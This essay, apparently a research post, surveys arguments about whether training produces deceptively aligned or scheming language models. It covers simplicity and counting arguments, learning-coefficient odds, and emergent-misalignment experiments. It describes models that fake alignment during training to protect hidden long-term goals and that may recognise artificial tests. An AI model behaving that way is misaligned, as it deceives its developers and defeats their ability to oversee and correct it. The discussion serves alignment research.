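People often discuss malign priors together with the danger that a network itself becomes an optimiser. One reply to nostalgebraist treats the malign universal prior as the idea of an inner optimiser applied to Solomonoff induction. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index of the debate, lists Hubinger's post on minimal circuits alongside the posts about simulated universes. However, Hubinger's counterexample needs only a circuit that runs a learning procedure, not a simulated universe.

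Hubinger and colleagues gave the standard account of inner optimisers, which they call mesa-optimisers, in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training selects a mesa-optimiser because it performs well, but its own objective may differ from the one that training rewards. As in Hubinger's counterexample, they expect varied tasks to make such models more likely. Deceptive alignment also requires the model to care about outcomes beyond the current training step, understand that training would change it if it performed badly, and expect training to end.

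| | Agents in a simulated world | Inner optimiser in the network |
|---|---|---|
| Location | A universe that a short program simulates | The network's own weights |
| Goal | Influence over other universes | Whatever objective training produced |
| Possible advantage | Saves the bits that would locate the user's data | Saves the weights that would store many separate answers |
| Computation needed | Enough for a civilisation to evolve | One pass through the network, or a chain of reasoning |
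| Gradual route for training | None known | Small improvements in planning or search |

The argument about simulated agents depends on two features specific to M. The short description of the agents' world is useful only with unlimited running time, and the agents save bits only if there is a user to locate in a universe. The argument for inner optimisers needs neither feature. It requires that search does well on the training tasks, that the network has enough weights and layers to carry out the search, and that gradient descent can find it. Replacing program length with λ changes only the estimate of how strongly the posterior favours an inner optimiser.

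An inner optimiser can also arise as a learning algorithm that suits the data better than the outer learner does. Suppose the outer prior gives the true source a penalty of 1,000 bits, and a learning algorithm that takes 300 bits to describe has a prior that gives the same source a penalty of 500 bits. The total penalty through this algorithm is 800 bits, so it receives 2²⁰⁰ times the weight of a direct description of the source. Its prior then determines how the combined system generalises.

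One participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post thinks this is a plausible outcome of Solomonoff induction with a time limit, because a search over so many programs may well find a better induction algorithm. Another doubts it, because running a program through a general learner is almost never the shortest way to write that program. Both can be right about different cases, since using a general learner lengthens the description of any one program but can still help when the learner infers the details from the data.

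Language models already do something like this when they learn a task from examples in the prompt. That ability makes a model a learner but doesn't give it a goal. It would become an inner optimiser in the worrying sense only if it chose its predictions to cause some outcome.

Agents can also enter a language model through its data. People wrote most of the training text to achieve something, so a good predictor has to represent their goals, and predicting a deceptive author accurately means producing deceptive text. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger and other colleagues warned that a model that predicts text well may predict what a misaligned AI would write. This problem doesn't come from the prior, since even a learner with exactly the right prior would make the same prediction.

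## Simplicity arguments about deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model gives the same answers on the training data as an aligned one, so both have the same training loss. Which one a training run produces then depends on inductive bias. People who argue about this usually claim that one model is simpler, often without explaining what they mean by "simple".

### Short goals

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argued that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. He assumes that the training tasks are so varied that a model has to understand exactly what its developers want in order to do well. A model can then perform perfectly with any of these goals:

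- the developers' full objective, which the model stores in its weights and pursues for its own sake
- a pointer to something in the model's picture of the world, such as "whatever my developers want"
- any long-term goal at all, such as collecting gold coins, if the model also expects that pleasing its developers will get it through training with this goal intact

Hubinger measures a model's simplicity by the length of the code needed to write its algorithm into its weights. He divides each model into a picture of the world, a planning procedure and a goal. The picture and the procedure have to be about equally good in every case, so only the goal affects the comparison. The developers' objective may take a long description, but a deceptive model's own goal, such as "gold coins", stays short even if that objective is complicated. The deceptive model works out what the developers want each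 time it runs, so it doesn't have to store their objective. This makes it slower but doesn't lengthen its code.

The pointer is the weak spot in this argument. All the models already represent what the developers want, so a pointer to that representation might add only a few bits. Hubinger replies that it is hard to specify a pointer that is right in every situation. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a simple pointer to its mother, but that pointer is wrong if a human raised the duckling.

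Hubinger doesn't estimate the size of the deceptive model's advantage, which he describes as the number of bits by which alignment is "underwater". If the number is 10, he thinks something as simple as training several models might be enough, but 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. The argument also assumes that similar training runs converge on the same simple solution, which he considered slightly more likely than not. For the case where the early course of training decides the outcome, he makes a separate argument, not based on simplicity, about which changes gradient descent can easily make.

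### Counting goals

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith calls deceptive models schemers and finds that much of the case for expecting them rests on a counting argument. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Schemers therefore outnumber other models among those that get high reward, so other things being equal, training should produce one. Carlsmith finds the argument from short goals less persuasive, partly because the reduction in length seems to him "quite small".

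Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do anything outside its training set. They give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 training problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,096,561 functions fit the training data. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the remaining problems right, but trained networks do generalise.

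Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, though ordinary training avoids them. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a held-out set, the networks reached near-perfect training accuracy but did no better than chance on other new data.

Belrose and Pope fault the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some, because its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. They also reject the appeal to simplicity. If a simple hypothesis is one with a short code, in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, then "simple" just means "likely". If "simple" refers to the actual biases of neural networks, they think the evidence points against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change,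 whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could succeed.

Belrose and Pope add that the literature on scheming seems to have grown out of Christiano's ideas about malign agents in Solomonoff induction, and that neural networks do not resemble Solomonoff induction. They put the probability that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

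### Counting parameter settings

The overfitting example relies on counting functions. Hubinger answered that the counting arguments he accepts are about parameter settings, and simple functions correspond to far more settings than complex ones. Counting settings therefore predicts that networks will generalise, which agrees with experiments on random networks by Valle Pérez and colleagues. The example refutes the idea that all functions are equally likely, but it leaves open whether deceptive networks occupy more of the parameter space than aligned ones.

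A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that the counting argument and the argument from short goals become the same when we count parameter settings. Suppose 50 bits of a network encode its goal. An aligned model needs one particular string there, but any string will do for a schemer, so schemers have about 2⁵⁰ times as many settings. Equivalently, the aligned model's description is 50 bits longer. If the machinery for scheming takes 30 extra bits elsewhere, the ratio falls to 2²⁰, or about a million.

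These numbers hold only if the goal has its own place in the weights, which Belrose and Pope doubt. They see goals as descriptions of patterns of behaviour, and they expect a network trained as a whole to do better than one with an interchangeable goal. If they are right, the 50 free bits do not exist.

The commenters also disagreed about whether better training data would help. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand edge of a video game level learned to go right instead. Moving the coin to a random place in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. But a capable schemer would have collected the coin in every episode, so such data would not count against it.

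| Argument | Meaning of "simple" or "more" | What it assumes about training |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive goals are shorter | Length of the goal's description in the weights | Training favours short descriptions, and the goal has a description of its own |
| There are more deceptive goals | Number of goals that lead to high reward | Deceptive goals are not individually so unlikely that their number stops mattering |
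| There are more functions that overfit | Number of functions that fit the data | All these functions are equally likely, which experiments contradict |
| Networks prefer smooth functions | How little the output changes with the input | The preference also holds for the behaviour of very capable models |

### The odds in terms of λ

λ turns the argument about parameter settings into one about volumes, with a definite formula. Suppose one region of parameter space contains deceptive networks, another contains aligned ones, and both have the same training loss. Leaving out the smaller terms of the free energy, the posterior odds between them are n to the power of the difference in λ. With a gap of 5 and a million samples, the odds are 10³⁰ to 1 in favour of the region with the lower λ, an advantage of 69 nats.

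A loss advantage of 0.0001 nats per sample for the other region adds up to 100 nats over a million samples, which gives odds of about 3 × 10¹³ to 1 in that region's favor. The two regions are equally probable at about 670,000 samples. A deceptive model could incur that much extra loss by making one 10-bit error every 69,000 samples, for instance by wrongly concluding that it was no longer in training. Equal loss is therefore a very strong assumption.

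If each possible goal corresponds to a separate region and all these regions have the same λ, a million goals multiply the deceptive volume by a million. This adds 13.8 nats to the log volume, as much as a difference of 1 in λ at a million samples, and the amount doesn't change with more data.

If the deceptive model's goal is instead stored in weights that can vary continuously without affecting the training loss, those weights contribute nothing to λ, whereas each could contribute up to ½ in an aligned model. With 100 such weights, the deceptive model's λ could be lower by as much as 50, an advantage of about 690 nats at a million samples that would grow with log n. But this requires that the choice of goal not affect training performance. If some goals distracted the model slightly from its tasks, the loss would no longer be flat along those weights, and they would add to the complexity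 penalty once there were enough data.

To find out whether the odds favour an aligned or a deceptive network, researchers would need one of each with the same architecture and training data. They would also need a way to tell the two apart, since they behave the same in training. At a million samples, an error of 0.000001 nats in the loss difference shifts the log odds by one nat, and an error of 1 in the λ difference shifts them by 13.8 nats. LLC estimates depend so much on the sampler's settings that a λ difference of 5 would be hard to detect in a large language model.

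No one appears to have published λ values for an aligned and a deceptive solution to the same task.

### Two ways to check brackets

The closest measurements of λ come from a much simpler choice between two solutions. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a small transformer to decide whether strings of brackets are correctly nested. The training data contain no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in a wrong order, such as "))((", so a network can get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by merely counting. Testing the network on the excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, because it accepts them only if it is counting.

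Wang and Murfet estimated how giving more weight to each training string would change the LLC of networks that follow each rule. They used these estimates to design extra training strings, which both rules label identically, and trained 100 new networks on each version of the data.

| Training data | Effect on the LLC | Mean accuracy on the excluded strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 0.310 |
| With extra strings that are correctly nested except for two surplus closing brackets | Rises for networks that check nesting, hardly changes for those that count | 0.004 |
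| With extra strings that have nearly equal numbers of each bracket | Falls for all networks, most for those that check nesting | 0.497 |

In both cases, the networks moved towards the rule whose LLC had improved relative to the other. In the first, all 100 networks learned to count. Wang and Murfet had designed the nearly equal strings to raise the LLC of networks that count, so that experiment worked for a different reason than they expected. The extra strings may also have changed training in ways unrelated to λ, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

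The result on the original data fits the formula less well. With equal losses, a gap of 1 in λ at 100,000 samples would favor one rule by 100,000 to 1, so sampling from the posterior would almost always give that rule. But training produced both rules, so either the gap was very small or the starting weights and data order mattered a good deal. Neither rule involves deception, and Wang and Murfet describe the link between gradient descent and the posterior as a hypothesis.

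### Narrow and general misalignment

Large language models provide evidence about a related choice, though nobody has measured it with λ. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, by Turner, Soligo and colleagues, studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on narrowly harmful examples makes it misaligned across many subjects. Experts surveyed before its discovery was published found it highly unexpected.

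In a 2025 research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, members of the same team asked why the model doesn't learn just the narrow behaviour. They fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. They also tried mixing in good advice on other subjects, but the model became generally misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad. When they added enough good advice to prevent this, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

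The team obtained a narrow version by penalizing any change in the model's answers outside medicine. That version gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The team compared it with the generally misaligned version in three set-ups: a single vector added to the model's internal activations, and small sets of extra weights in two sizes.

- **Efficiency:** The general solution reached a lower training loss, typically with a smaller parameter norm.
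- **Robustness:** When the team added random noise to the weights, the loss of the narrow solution rose faster at every noise level.
- **Stability:** When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one.

The update plots the differences in loss and norm but doesn't give numbers for them. The noise test is related to λ, because a solution that tolerates more noise probably has more settings around it that are nearly optimal. But the test uses only particular noise levels and adds noise only to the added weights, with the rest of the model fixed. Because the general solution had the lower loss, a Bayesian learner with enough data would prefer it whatever its λ, so the experiment doesn't isolate a preference for simplicity.

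One team member suggested that the narrow model loses accuracy because it needs an internal check for medical questions. When the check misses one, the model gives the bad answer a very low probability, so the loss is large. A reader doubted this, since language models recognise medical questions easily.

The generally misaligned model isn't deceptive, because it gives harmful answers openly. If anything, the result suggests that one unconditional behaviour is easier for networks to learn than a behaviour with an exception, which would make a model that behaves well only during training less likely. But Hubinger's deceptive model doesn't need to learn an exception, because it can work out when to behave well by planning towards its goal.

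Later work supports parts of this account. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to reach other solutions by changing the learning schedule, but found no strong runs that were better aligned on broad questions at a similar or lower training loss. The models' activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned particular answers would be afterwards, so the tendency seems to come partly from earlier training.

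The effect is also less robust than it first appeared. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, largely because the responses differed in length. With the lengths matched, models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the reason for the broad generalisation contested and cites evidence that misalignment rates for the same outputs change substantially with the judge or threshold used. The 40% figure is therefore only a rough guide.

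### Why the theory might matter for alignment

*You Are What You Eat* (2025), by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland, Murfet and colleagues, argues that singular learning theory bears on alignment even without a deceptive model. Most alignment techniques shape the training data and affect the model's internal structure only indirectly. Human values involve many edge cases and subtle distinctions, so a rule that gets most training examples right could be much simpler than the behaviour the developers intended. Because the posterior trades off loss against λ, it can favour such a rule at first, even though the intended behaviour has the lowest loss.

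A shortcut of this kind makes mistakes in training, so enough data will eliminate it. A perfect deceiver has the same loss as the aligned model, so if it also has the lower λ, more data will only increase the deceiver's advantage.

As evidence that gradient descent also finds simple solutions first, they cite Carroll and colleagues, who trained transformers on linear regression problems. The networks first approached a solution that generalised, with a lower estimated LLC, and later moved to one that memorised the training problems, with a higher LLC. This order fits the theory, but since the simpler solution was the one that generalised, a preference for low λ can favour the behaviour developers want as well as a shortcut.

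To the objection that trial and error may be enough to align AI systems, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that engineers built steam engines without much theory until high pressures caused fatal accidents and made thermodynamics necessary. They accept that critics may be right that a deep understanding of training is out of reach. They also acknowledge that in reinforcement learning the model's own actions determine the data it sees, so the theory would have to cover data that are not independent draws from one distribution.

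### Behaviour outside the training distribution

The most serious limitation of λ for this purpose is that it accounts only for inputs from the training distribution, while deceptive and aligned models differ on inputs outside it.

Hubinger gives an example of two rules that agree throughout training. A network sees blue shapes of one kind and red shapes of another, and can learn to sort them by colour or by shape. Real networks consistently learn colour. To see what λ contributes, let c and s stand for colour and shape. Each is 1 or −1, and they are always equal in training. The model predicts w₁c + w₂s plus Gaussian noise, and the excess loss is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)².

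The settings with the lowest training loss form the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, and λ is ½ at every point on it. At (1, 0) the model sorts by colour and at (0, 1) by shape, so the two give opposite answers once the colours are swapped. Yet one can move along the line from one to the other without changing the loss. Two Turing machines that compute the same function can also have different learning coefficients. Bushnaq's volume, which requires agreement on every input, would distinguish sorting by colour from sorting by shape.

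Measuring λ on several datasets can reveal more than a single value. In the bracket task, Wang and Murfet added only strings on which the two rules agree, yet the LLCs changed by different amounts. Such measurements could therefore distinguish solutions that agree on all the training data, though they don't show which one the developers want. Wang and Murfet knew which networks checked the nesting because they could test them on the excluded strings. The corresponding test for a deceptive model would be a situation in which it believes it can safely pursue its own goal, but a capable model might recognise that the situation is artificial.
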